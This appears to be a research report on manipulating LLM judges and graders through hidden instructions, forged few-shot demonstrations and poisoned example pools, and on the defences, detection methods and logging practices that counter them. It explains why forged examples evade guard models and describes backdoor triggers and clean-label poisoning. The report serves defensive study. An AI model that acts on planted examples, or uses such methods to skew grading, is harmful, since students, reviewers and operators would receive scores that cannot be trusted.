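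People sometimes notice hidden text. The organizers of two machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, hid instructions in papers sent out for review in 2026 to catch reviewers who used chatbots against the rules. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a NeurIPS reviewer who found the text after converting a paper to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that ICML caught about 2 per cent of its authors breaking the rules as reviewers and rejected their papers. A reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into a chatbot is unlikely to add graded examples, so an attacker would usually have no genuine demonstrations to alter.

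The evidence on hiring is the weakest. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions in about 1 per cent of them. That figure doesn't show how many of these applicants were assessed by an LLM judge or got an interview because of the instructions. An employer that used past recruits' résumés as few-shot examples would be relying on text written by applicants, some of whom may have hidden instructions in it.

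## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences help against either forged demonstrations or pool poisoning, but not both. The best tested defence against forged demonstrations is a good guard model, which screens submissions before the judge sees them, though it missed about a fifth of the forgeries. The most promising defence against pool poisoning is a vote among several judges that each see different examples, but this idea has been tested in model training, not on LLM judges.

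| Defence | Against forged demonstrations | Against pool poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the judge's prompt | Hardly helps | No | Almost nothing |
| Guard model | Catches most or almost none, depending on the guard | Only if it also screens new examples | An extra model call and some false alarms |
| Second grading against a false reference answer | Untested | No | An extra model call |
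| Random separators, adversarial examples and a warning together | Works on some text classifiers | No | Up to 12 points of accuracy |
| Access control, source records, review and contributor limits | No | Partly | Staff time |
| Voting over separate example sets | No | Yes, if few sets contain bad examples | Several calls per submission |
| No demonstrations | No | Yes | Accuracy on some tasks |
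| Comparing pairs | Untested | Unclear | Many more calls |
| Panel of different models | Probably not | Not if they share the examples | Several calls per submission |

### Warnings and guard models

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the grading prompt. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested four versions. The first came before the student's answer and labelled everything between two markers as data. The second came after the answer and listed common tricks, such as injected scores and imitation delimiters. The third restated the official rubric and score range at the end of the prompt, and the fourth combined all three. The table compares these warnings with PIGuard, the best guard model in the study. It shows how often each attack raised a score, averaged over the four subjects.

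| Grader | Forged, no defence | Forged, warning | Forged, PIGuard | Direct instructions, no defence | Direct, warning | Direct, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 73% | 15% | 77% | 54% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 56% | 23% | 88% | 56% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 40% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 84% | 17% | 60% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 73% | 18% | 100% | 95% | 7% |
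| Average | 68% | 65% | 18% | 66% | 46% | 8% |

Warnings cut the success rate of direct instructions by 20 percentage points on average, but the success rate of forged demonstrations by only 2 or 3. The average score gain from forged demonstrations also hardly changed, falling from 0.25 to 0.23 of the scoring range. With GPT-5-mini, their success rate rose, perhaps because so many of the successes were tiny shifts that could occur by chance. The warnings do little harm, since they changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1 per cent.

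PIGuard did much better, but its figures hold only if every flagged answer gets back the score it would have had without the attack. In practice, someone has to remove the forged text and grade what is left.

PIGuard caught 94 per cent of direct instructions and 78 per cent of forged demonstrations. It caught more than 90 per cent of forged demonstrations in chemistry and artificial intelligence, but only about half in earth science, where they had produced the largest average gain.

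Judging by the study's figures, PIGuard wrongly flagged only about half a per cent of honest answers. But if just one answer in a hundred contained forged demonstrations, about four in ten flagged answers would be honest, so a flag justifies checking an answer but doesn't prove cheating.

A different guard would have given almost no protection. OSS-Guard caught 96 per cent of direct instructions but only 3 per cent of forged demonstrations, so an operator can't judge a guard by how well it catches direct instructions. Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, caught no forged demonstrations. A general-purpose model used as a guard caught between 10 and 57 per cent, depending on the subject, the grader and the policy in its prompt, but usually more than half of its alarms were false.

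### Why examples without commands get past filters

Most filters look for an instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of planted text in digital investigations, finds that current defences share the assumption that an attack will contain one. DataSentinel, for example, adds a test instruction to the input and raises an alarm if something in the input stops the model from following it. A forged demonstration contains no instruction, so the model can follow the test instruction and still grade too generously.

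Guards trained on past attacks have a similar problem, because those attacks are mostly commands. A forged demonstration consists of an answer, a score and a reason, all of which are normal in a grading system. A line such as "Score: 3. Reason: all three ideas" is suspicious only because a student wrote it.

Checking the judge's output doesn't solve this. Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that when a grader followed a planted command, its stated reasons often mentioned the command, for instance by referring to an updated instruction, so they used a second guard to look for such remarks. A forged demonstration contains no new instruction to mention, so the grader's reasons may read like ordinary praise.

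False evidence doesn't always work, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test of eight code-review models in which planted comments claiming the code had already been audited did not significantly change the models' verdicts.

### Defences that don't depend on finding a command

An operator can also test whether a high score depends on the answer being right. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) had a judge mark each answer twice, first against the true reference answer and then against a deliberately false one. A right answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If an answer passes both times, the judge was probably responding to something other than its content.

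They tested this on 600 questions with an attack that contains no command, in which the attacker submits the question itself, slightly reworded. Under normal marking, this fooled GPT-4o 96 per cent of the time and o1 almost every time. With the second marking, the F1 score for detecting attacks was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.998 for o1, but the share of right answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 97.8 to 94.7 per cent. The method also needs a capable judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was only 0.52.

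Liu, Kondo and colleagues count few-shot and many-shot attacks among those their method should detect, but didn't test it on them. It might miss many forged demonstrations, because it looks for answers that pass even against a false reference. With Claude, forged demonstrations raised scores by an average of 14% of the scoring range. An answer with that boost could still score badly against the false reference and so avoid detection. Essays also usually have no single reference answer to falsify.

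Another option is to clean the submission before grading, which also settles what to do with a flagged answer. *SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Mistral-7B to strip manipulative text from students' answers, then passed the cleaned answers to an unmodified Mistral-7B for grading. On two university exams, planted text had raised grades by about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the filter removed most of the increase.

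The defence required an extra model call, and the system then tended to grade networking answers too low. Anghel and colleagues recommend checking and recalibrating it for each course. They tested commands, fake rubrics and hidden comments, but not forged examples. A filter that kept only the text answering the question should delete forged examples about other questions, but it might be less effective against one about the same question.

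For short answers, a length limit would have almost no downside. A 150-word limit would block the 32 forged demonstrations used in the Michigan State experiment. But a single forged example might still fit, and one was enough to fool the classifiers that He, Huang and colleagues attacked.

### Protecting the boundary

He, Huang and colleagues tried three changes to a classifier's prompt to stop their Template attack, which disguises a harmful text as an example with a label:

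- **Random separators.** Strings that an attacker can't guess replace words such as "Question:" and "Answer:".
- **Adversarial examples.** Some of the demonstrations are attacked texts with their correct labels.
- **Warnings.** The prompt says that the last message may contain fake claims, extra question-and-answer pairs or hidden harmful statements.

None of these reduced the Template attack's success when used alone in the reported results. According to the paper's introduction, random separators reduced it by up to 99.1 per cent, but the detailed results show no reduction for any version. The lack of effect is not very surprising, because the attack never needed to match the operator's separators.

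Combinations of defences worked better but reduced accuracy on ordinary texts. The table shows how many points each combination took off the attack success rate, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Toxic comments | Illicit promotion | Negative film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without defence | 88.4 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| Adversarial examples and warning | 0.8 (3.8) | 0 (3.5) | 0 (5.0) |
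| Adversarial examples and random separators | 0 (7.0) | 61.5 (19.9) | 1.4 (0.0) |
| All three, strongest version | 93.6 (11.6) | 100 (11.0) | 52.8 (2.5) |
| All three, milder version | 0 (4.2) | 32.3 (7.1) | Not reported |

In two tasks, the strongest version stopped the attack completely. It removed more points than the attack had gained, so the classifier caught disguised texts more often than undisguised ones. But the classifier also made 11 or 12 more mistakes per 100 ordinary texts. He, Huang and colleagues say the combined defence stops all their attacks and lowers accuracy by less than 5 points. Against the Template attack, the loss was that small only for film reviews, where the defence removed just over half of the attack's effect.

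The three changes may work only in combination. Random separators reliably mark where the operator's examples begin and end, but the model may not rely on them until it has seen a text with fake separators labelled as a single text. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why combining adversarial examples with random separators worked only on illicit promotion.

Marking the submission can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers put random start and end tags around the text to classify, accuracy on illicit promotion fell by 14 to 20 points, although it hardly changed for film reviews. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* describes an experiment in which spotlighting, a related technique that marks untrusted text throughout, cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. An attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so the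 operator should change the marks regularly.

### Do good examples protect a judge?

Ordinary good examples give little protection. Ding and colleagues added two or four such examples to the prompt of Qwen3-14B to counter their biased rubrics, which pass a benchmark but mislead the judge on its target data. They also tried a vote among three different models, and a stricter check that required a rubric to pass two benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge still lost.

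| Target data | No defence | Sound examples | Three models voting | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative tasks | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB (harmlessness) | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The column for sound examples shows the better of the results with two and four examples, so it slightly overstates the benefit. With another judge, Gemma-3-27B, the effect ranged from gain to harm. Four examples raised its accuracy on RMB from 60.5 to 67.8 per cent, while two lowered its accuracy on real user questions from 58.3 to 51.2 per cent.

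None of the examples came from the target data, so they may not have covered the points that the biased rubrics had changed.

The second benchmark helped most in three of the four cases and had no effect in the worst one. The test was also an easy one for the defence, because Ding and colleagues only picked again from rubrics they had already generated. An attacker who knew about both benchmarks could search for a rubric that passed both.

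Clean examples also help only sometimes when the model's weights are poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they improved performance under some attacks on training data, but they did little to repair the poisoned judge in *BadJudge*.

Examples that show the attack itself can work much better. He, Huang and colleagues made 10 to 15 per cent of a classifier's examples adversarial. The success rate of fake claims on toxic comments fell from 62 to 5 per cent, and that of hiding a text among harmless ones from 83 to 26 per cent. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2.4 points. However, the demonstrations and the test texts contained the same kinds of attack, so the results don't show whether the defence works against new kinds. A school could similarly include an example answer that contains forged grades but is scored only on what the student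 wrote, though the failure against the Template attack suggests this might not be enough.

### Keeping bad examples out of the pool

The simplest protection for an example pool is to let fewer people change it. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) found that attacks on the judge's own prompt worked better than attacks in submissions. This supports guarding anything that ends up in the prompt, including reviewers' corrections and the scores used to choose examples. Restricting access is less convenient, however, because products that learn from corrections improve fastest when many people can make them.

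Recording where each example came from lets the operator undo an attack, though it doesn't stop one. If a reviewer's account turns out to be compromised, the operator can remove everything submitted through it. The records also have to cover any guidelines that a language model derived from those examples, or the bad guidelines will stay in the prompt.

Operators can hold new examples for review before adding them to the pool. *Rapid Poison* (2026) tested a filter on a similar task, screening the sample jailbreaks that a guard model learns from. The filter wrongly rejected 3.8 per cent of clean samples and missed 10.3 per cent of poisoned ones. At those rates, an operator who received 1,000 new examples, ten of them poisoned, would have to check about 47 flagged examples by hand, and one poisoned example would probably still get through. Clean-label poisoning would be harder for reviewers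 to spot.

The same study tested a model trained to resist planted instructions. The guard's system uses a language model to write variations on each new sample. When poisoned samples hijacked that step, the finished guard rejected 98 per cent of harmless prompts about professional law. With the more resistant model writing the variations, the figure fell to zero. GUIDE and MemAlign also use a language model to write reasons or guidelines from stored examples, so the same change might help them. It would probably help less against a false score, which contains no instruction for the model to resist.

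Limiting each contributor's share of the examples restricts what one dishonest person can do. In the earlier pool of 100, allowing each contributor two examples instead of five would cut the share of prompts that include their examples from 23 per cent to about 10. The limit should apply to the students who wrote the answers as well as to the people who graded them. It fails if the attacker can open several accounts, and retrieving examples by similarity weakens it.

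### Voting over separate sets of examples

An operator can also limit the influence of any bad examples that get into the pool. The operator splits the pool into, say, seven sets with no examples in common, and the judge grades each submission once with each set. The score with the most votes becomes the grade, so one poisoned example can change at most one of the seven votes.

Suppose that with honest examples, five of the seven runs give the spoon answer a 2 and two give it a 3. If one poisoned example turns a 2 into a 3, the vote becomes four to three and the grade is still 2. If the vote had been four to three to begin with, the same example would have raised the grade. In general, if the winning score leads by g votes, the result is safe as long as the number of poisoned sets is no more than

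(g − 1) / 2, rounded down

| Honest vote | Lead | Poisoned sets it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 to 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 to 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

The guarantee is weakest for borderline answers, which are also the easiest to push up by a point. But it doesn't depend on the content of the poisoned example, because a false reason, a trigger and a subtle change of wording each count as one vote.

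The guarantee holds only if each set is chosen without reference to the others. Guidelines or an optimizer that drew on the whole pool would break it. If examples are retrieved by similarity, the search has to run separately within each set. An attacker who can add seven examples could reach all seven sets, but the operator can prevent this by putting everything from one contributor into the same set. One dishonest contributor then controls at most one vote, however many examples they add. The judge's random variation can also change votes, so the guarantee is exact only if the judge always gives the same score for the same prompt.

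The idea of using a majority vote as a defence comes from model training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a separate classifier on each part of a dataset and takes a majority vote. Related methods vote over random samples of the data and come with a mathematical guarantee.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested voting on language models. The attack altered 10 per cent of a preference dataset to make the model inject a chosen topic into its answers. With Trump as the topic, it succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time on a single model and 1.49 per cent on a group of 20 models that voted on each word fragment. With Starbucks, success fell from 24.3 to 1.56 per cent. If the altered data was spread evenly, all 20 models trained on some of it, so the guarantee can't explain the result.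 The drop may instead have occurred because each model trained on only a twentieth as many poisoned samples, since work by Souly, Rando and colleagues suggests that the number of such samples matters more than their share.

Splitting the pool of few-shot examples could benefit a prompt in the same way. ICLAttack worked best with more than four poisoned examples in one prompt, and splitting the pool would usually separate them. But a single example can influence a judge, so the benefit may be smaller than in training.

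Seven votes need seven model calls, but the total cost may rise less than sevenfold. If the judge's prompt would otherwise contain 42 examples, they can be split into six per call, so that only the rubric and the submission are repeated. Accuracy might not fall much either, since GPT-4o graded biology answers about as well with six examples per idea as with ten. The method doesn't protect against demonstrations forged inside the submission, because the submission appears in all seven prompts.

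### Doing without examples

An operator who uses no demonstrations has no pool to protect, and the prompts are shorter. Since examples hardly improve judges on average, leaving them out is reasonable unless a test against human scores shows a clear gain. The drawback is lower accuracy on tasks like those in the GUIDE experiments, where carefully chosen examples helped a judge a lot.

Zero-shot judges are still open to attack. The graders in the Michigan State experiment had no genuine demonstrations, and forged ones raised about two thirds of their scores. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that could make zero-shot judges give top scores to any text. The phrases also worked on models other than the one used to find them.

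Removing the examples might even make forged ones more effective, because no genuine strict examples would be left to counteract them. The Michigan State study didn't test this.

A small fixed set of examples is a compromise. A teacher can read six examples in a few minutes, check their scores and freeze the prompt, which removes most of the risk of pool poisoning. The examples should include borderline answers.

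### Comparing pairs

Asking a judge which of two answers is better may be safer than asking it to score one. Raina and colleagues found judges significantly more susceptible to attack phrases when scoring answers singly. One possible reason is that in a comparison the judge sees the manipulated answer beside an unmanipulated one. Maloyan and Namiot also recommend comparisons, but their evidence is weaker because they define effect size first as a change in score and later as the share of attacks that changed a verdict.

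Comparisons are not safe in general. Yin, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in search passages, and these almost always reversed GPT-4.1-mini's choice. None of these experiments used forged demonstrations.

Comparing every pair of answers from 100 students takes 4,950 calls, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and produces a ranking instead of grades. Comparing each answer with a few stored answers of known quality needs far fewer calls and gives grades. But those stored answers are effectively an example pool, and someone who altered one could shift every grade that depended on it.

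### Panels of different models

Maloyan and Namiot found that panels resisted planted commands much better than single judges. Their strongest attack, which refined its text by trial and error, succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average against one model. It succeeded 48 per cent of the time against three models of the same type, 39 per cent against three of different types, 27 per cent against five and 19 per cent against seven. The paper names only five models as judges, so it is unclear which models made up the panel of seven.

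A panel helps only if the attack fails against most of its judges. If an attack has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding against each of seven independent judges, it will succeed against a majority about 20 per cent of the time. If the chance is 65 per cent, it will succeed against a majority about 80 per cent of the time, which is worse than using one judge.

A majority vote among several judges seems to be a poor defence against forged demonstrations. In the test of five Michigan State graders, forged demonstrations raised between 47 and 85 per cent of scores, depending on the grader, with an average of 68 per cent. If those graders had made their mistakes independently, at least three of the five would have raised their scores for about 82 per cent of answers. Many of those rises would be small, and a panel of carefully chosen models could do better. But a panel that resists commands could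 still be easy to mislead with examples.

Panels do not fix pool poisoning if every member reads the same examples. In the rubric study, a panel of three models with the same biased rubric recovered at most 3.7 points of lost accuracy. An operator who already pays for a panel can give each model its own set of examples at no extra cost. One bad example would then reach only one member, but the winning score would have a smaller lead if the models often disagreed.

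## How can an operator tell that the examples have been altered?

The most practical test is to regrade a fixed set of submissions whenever the examples change and see whether the scores move in one direction. This catches a general shift but usually misses a backdoor. If the scores move, the operator can try to trace the change to particular examples, although researchers have tested most tracing methods on random errors or other kinds of planted text.

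### Why an accuracy check can miss it

Operators usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with human graders. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, this check would not have revealed a shift of almost 30 percentage points. On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with the human verdict on 63.5 per cent of answers when given the skewed set, in which three of the four examples were accepted, and on 59 to 68.5 per cent when given the other three sets. The pattern on MSVD-QA was the same. Correcting for chance agreement would not have revealed the shift either, because the skewed set's kappa was within the range of the other prompts.

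The number of mistakes hardly changed, but nearly all of them now favoured the person being judged. An operator should therefore track the average score and the direction of errors, as well as agreement.

Averages can also hide a change that affects few submissions. Suppose an altered example earns students an extra point out of three for using a certain argument, and 5 per cent of students use it. The average score rises by less than 2 per cent of the range.

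The check items need to be secret and to resemble the submissions that the judge will grade. The biased rubrics of Ding and colleagues passed even on benchmark items not used in the search, but failed on other data.

### A control set

A control set consists of real submissions that have trusted human scores and never enter the example pool. People who can edit the pool should not be able to see the control set. Each submission needs at least two human graders, because the two people in the video-question study disagreed on about one answer in seven.

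The operator grades the control set once with examples known to be sound and saves the scores. After every change to the pool, the judge grades the set again, and the operator subtracts each old score from the new one. The number of controls needed to detect an average shift of δ is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) · σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning that the test catches a real shift of this size four times in five, z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 0.25 of the score range and δ is 0.05, then

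n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · 0.25 / 0.05)² = 14² = 196

On a scale from 0 to 3, a shift of 0.05 is what would happen if 15 answers in 100 each gained a point. Smaller shifts need many more controls:

| Average shift, as a share of the range | Controls needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 |

Part of σ is the judge's own random variation, which the operator can reduce by having the judge grade each control several times and averaging the scores. Halving σ would reduce the number of controls needed from 196 to 49.

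Large shifts are easy to catch. By the same formula, comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on about 25 answers would have exposed the skewed examples on NExT-QA, and about 60 would have been enough on MSVD-QA.

Frequent testing causes false alarms. If the pool changes 20 times and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one alarm is about 64 per cent. Lowering the risk per test to 1 per cent raises the number of controls needed to about 292. A patient attacker could also add bad examples so slowly that no single change moves the average much. The operator should therefore compare new scores with the original ones, not just with last week's.

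A new version of the model can shift the scores too. Running the new version with the old examples shows how much of the shift comes from the model.

These are sound measurement practices, but none of the studies described here tested a control set against someone tampering with a judge's examples. Ahmad and colleagues came closest, but their study included no attacker trying to avoid detection.

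### What the control set misses

A backdoor barely changes the average score. If 1 per cent of submissions contained the trigger and each rose from the lowest score to the highest, the average would rise by 0.01 of the score range, and the operator would need 4,900 controls to detect it. That number is enough only if the controls contain the trigger as often as new submissions do. Controls collected before the attacker chose an unusual phrase as the trigger probably won't contain it.

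A shift in one group of answers is easier to find if the operator knows which group to test. In the example of the favoured argument, a test of the overall average would need about 1,764 controls. A set of 196 would contain only about ten answers that use the argument, but ten could be enough if the operator tested them separately, because each answer's score would rise by a third of the range. Operators can include enough controls from each topic, language or class that matters to them. This only works for groups they have thought of, and each additional group they test adds another chance of a false alarm.

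An operator could also search the pool for phrases that several high-scoring examples share, add them to control answers and see whether the scores rise. This should expose a repeated trigger sentence like the one in ICLAttack. It would probably miss a trigger that is a writing style, and no one has published a test of this method on a judge.

### Comparing whole sets of examples

To find out whether the examples caused a shift, an operator can grade the controls without any examples. The result is not a neutral baseline, though. With no examples, the video-question judge accepted 55 per cent of answers on the full NExT-QA test, close to the 54 to 58 per cent it accepted with the four sets that were not skewed towards acceptance. The skewed set stood out at 82 per cent. On MSVD-QA, however, the judge accepted 78 per cent without examples, 66 to 69 per cent with the four other sets and 83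 per cent with the skewed one. An operator who trusted the zero-shot figure would have suspected the wrong sets. (These figures also include the examples' effect on the model that wrote the answers.)

Comparing several sets with each other worked better. The skewed set was at least 14 points above every other set on both datasets. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using at least four sets and reporting how much their results vary. If someone spread bad examples evenly across all the sets, no set would stand out.

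### Removing one example at a time

The obvious way to find the bad example within a set is to remove each one in turn:

influence of example i = score with all the examples − score without example i

Removing one example at a time can fail to reveal tampering when several examples are bad. In the toy case of the strict and lenient graders, five over-generous examples lead the judge to give the spoon answer a 3. Removing any one of them lowers the probability of a 3 only from 84 to 75 per cent, so the grade stays the same and no single example seems responsible.

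In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in question answering and summarizing. They planted a malicious instruction in five places in a long document, or added five false texts to a search database, and used each tracing method to pick the five most influential passages. When they removed one passage at a time, only 17 to 34 per cent of the passages picked were malicious. Giving the model each passage by itself raised this to 75 to 98 per cent, but that method fails when passages have an effect only in combination. It would also miss a bias that comes from the mix of examples.

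TracLLM divides the text into groups, keeps the groups that most influenced the model's output, splits each in half and repeats until single passages remain. Its precision, the share of passages it flagged that were malicious, was 78 to 98 per cent, but each search took 1.5 to 11 minutes.

### Faster ways to trace planted text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of passages instead. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

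log odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it was removed, and the fitted weight wᵢ measures the passage's influence. As few as 32 random removals gave useful estimates for a text of 98 sentences. In tests with planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time, but its precision was lower, at 72 to 90 per cent, in the TracLLM tests with several malicious passages.

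*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the TracLLM group, uses the model's attention instead. Several malicious passages that support the same answer can split the attention between them, so each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore measures attention on 30 random selections of the passages and averages the results. Precision rose to between 89 and 99 per cent, and each search took 6 to 44 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. In one test, removing the five passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 77 to 1 per cent.

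AttnTrace needs access to a model's attention weights, which companies don't reveal for closed models. With the small open model Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in, it still found 92 per cent of the planted instructions behind GPT-5's wrong answers. It also took about 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper that GPT-4o-mini had reviewed favourably. That is a single case, but of these tests it is the most similar to LLM judging.

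In the test that most resembles a poisoned example pool, the researchers put three records with a hidden trigger into a healthcare agent's memory. AttnTrace traced the agent's harmful actions back to those records with high precision and recall. The researchers also designed an attack to evade AttnTrace and report that AttnTrace withstood it.

### Measuring the influence of demonstrations

Two other methods were designed for demonstrations, but their tests used random errors in text classification.

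Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, add examples to a prompt in many random orders and value each example by the average change in accuracy when it is added. When they flipped 10 labels in a pool of 100, the 20 lowest-valued examples included five to seven of the flipped ones, compared with two expected by chance. An operator who reviewed only those 20 would still miss three to five flipped examples.

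The method also takes many model calls. With 100 random orders of eight examples and 196 controls, it would need 156,800 gradings, not counting the zero-shot runs.

*DETAIL* (2024) is much faster. It treats the model as if it fits a line to the examples' hidden states, then estimates how much each example affects the fit. The researchers gave 20 examples, four with wrong labels, to Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B. DETAIL found the wrong labels much sooner than the method of removing one example at a time, which did about as well as random guessing.

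DETAIL needs access to a model's hidden states, but its results can carry over to closed models. When DETAIL used Vicuna-7B to choose which examples to drop, GPT-3.5's accuracy averaged 71 per cent, compared with 54 per cent when the choice was random.

| Method | What the test contained | Result | Cost | Tested against an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 4 wrong labels in 20 examples | About as good as chance | About 10 times DETAIL's | No |
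| Remove one at a time | Malicious passages | 17–34% precision | 19–464 seconds | Yes |
| Test each alone | Malicious passages | 75–98% precision | 2–5 seconds | Yes |
| TracLLM | Malicious passages | 78–98% precision | 96–645 seconds | Yes |
| AttnTrace | Malicious passages | 89–99% precision | 6–44 seconds | Yes |
| DemoShapley | 10 wrong labels in 100 examples | 5–7 found in the lowest 20 | Many model calls | No |
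| DETAIL | 4 wrong labels in 20 examples | Much better than chance | Under a second | No |

Deliberate tampering may be harder to find than random errors. A method that looks for outliers should have trouble detecting clean-label poisoning, where every score is correct. If most of the scores are too generous, it might even flag the correct, stricter one.

Tracing a score back to the examples may also be harder when the judge explains its reasoning first. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) had a model reason step by step before answering, and one tracing method then assigned over 80 per cent of the influence to the reasoning rather than the examples. Tracing such a judge's score might lead only to its own explanation, so the operator would have to trace the explanation as well.

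### What to log

Tracing and regrading are possible only if the operator can reconstruct the prompt behind each score. The log for each judgment should contain:

- **The examples.** Their exact text, scores and reasons, in the order in which they appeared.
- **Their history.** The version of the pool, who wrote and graded each example, who changed it and when.
- **Anything derived from them.** Guidelines, generated reasons and the settings of any program that chose the examples.
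- **The judgment.** The submission, rubric, model version and settings, the full output and, where available, the probability of each score.

The order of the examples also matters. In the *DETAIL* experiments, an example with a wrong label generally did the most harm in the middle of the list. The judge's probabilities are useful because they can change before its grade does. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record them, so they couldn't confirm their explanation of why accepted examples had so much more effect than rejected ones.

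If a system retrieves different examples for every submission, the log must list the ones used each time, because a copy of the pool does not show which were retrieved. People who can edit the pool should not be able to edit the log, or an attacker could alter the examples and hide the change.

### Regrading past submissions

Once an operator finds a bad example, they can use the log to identify which scores it could have affected. An example that appeared in 5 per cent of prompts could have affected about 500 of every 10,000 scores. It could also have affected judgments that relied on a guideline derived from it.

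Deleting the example can introduce a new bias. In a set of two accepted and two rejected answers, deleting a rejected one leaves mostly accepted ones. It is safer to replace the example with a checked one of similar quality, then run the control set before regrading anything.

Even if the bad example had no effect, 20 to 45 of those 500 verdicts would change by chance at the rate seen among general-purpose judges in the phishing test (4 to 9 per cent). The operator can estimate this chance variation by grading the affected submissions several times with the old examples and several times with the corrected ones, using the same model version. A person should review the submissions where the two averages differ enough to change the grade.

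If the old model version is no longer available, the operator can't separate the effect of the example from that of the new model. The operator can still regrade the affected submissions, but needs to check the new model against the control set first.

These logging and regrading steps are also good practice, but no published study has tested them against an attacker. A realistic test would plant bad examples in a working grading system and measure how many of the affected grades the operator found and corrected.
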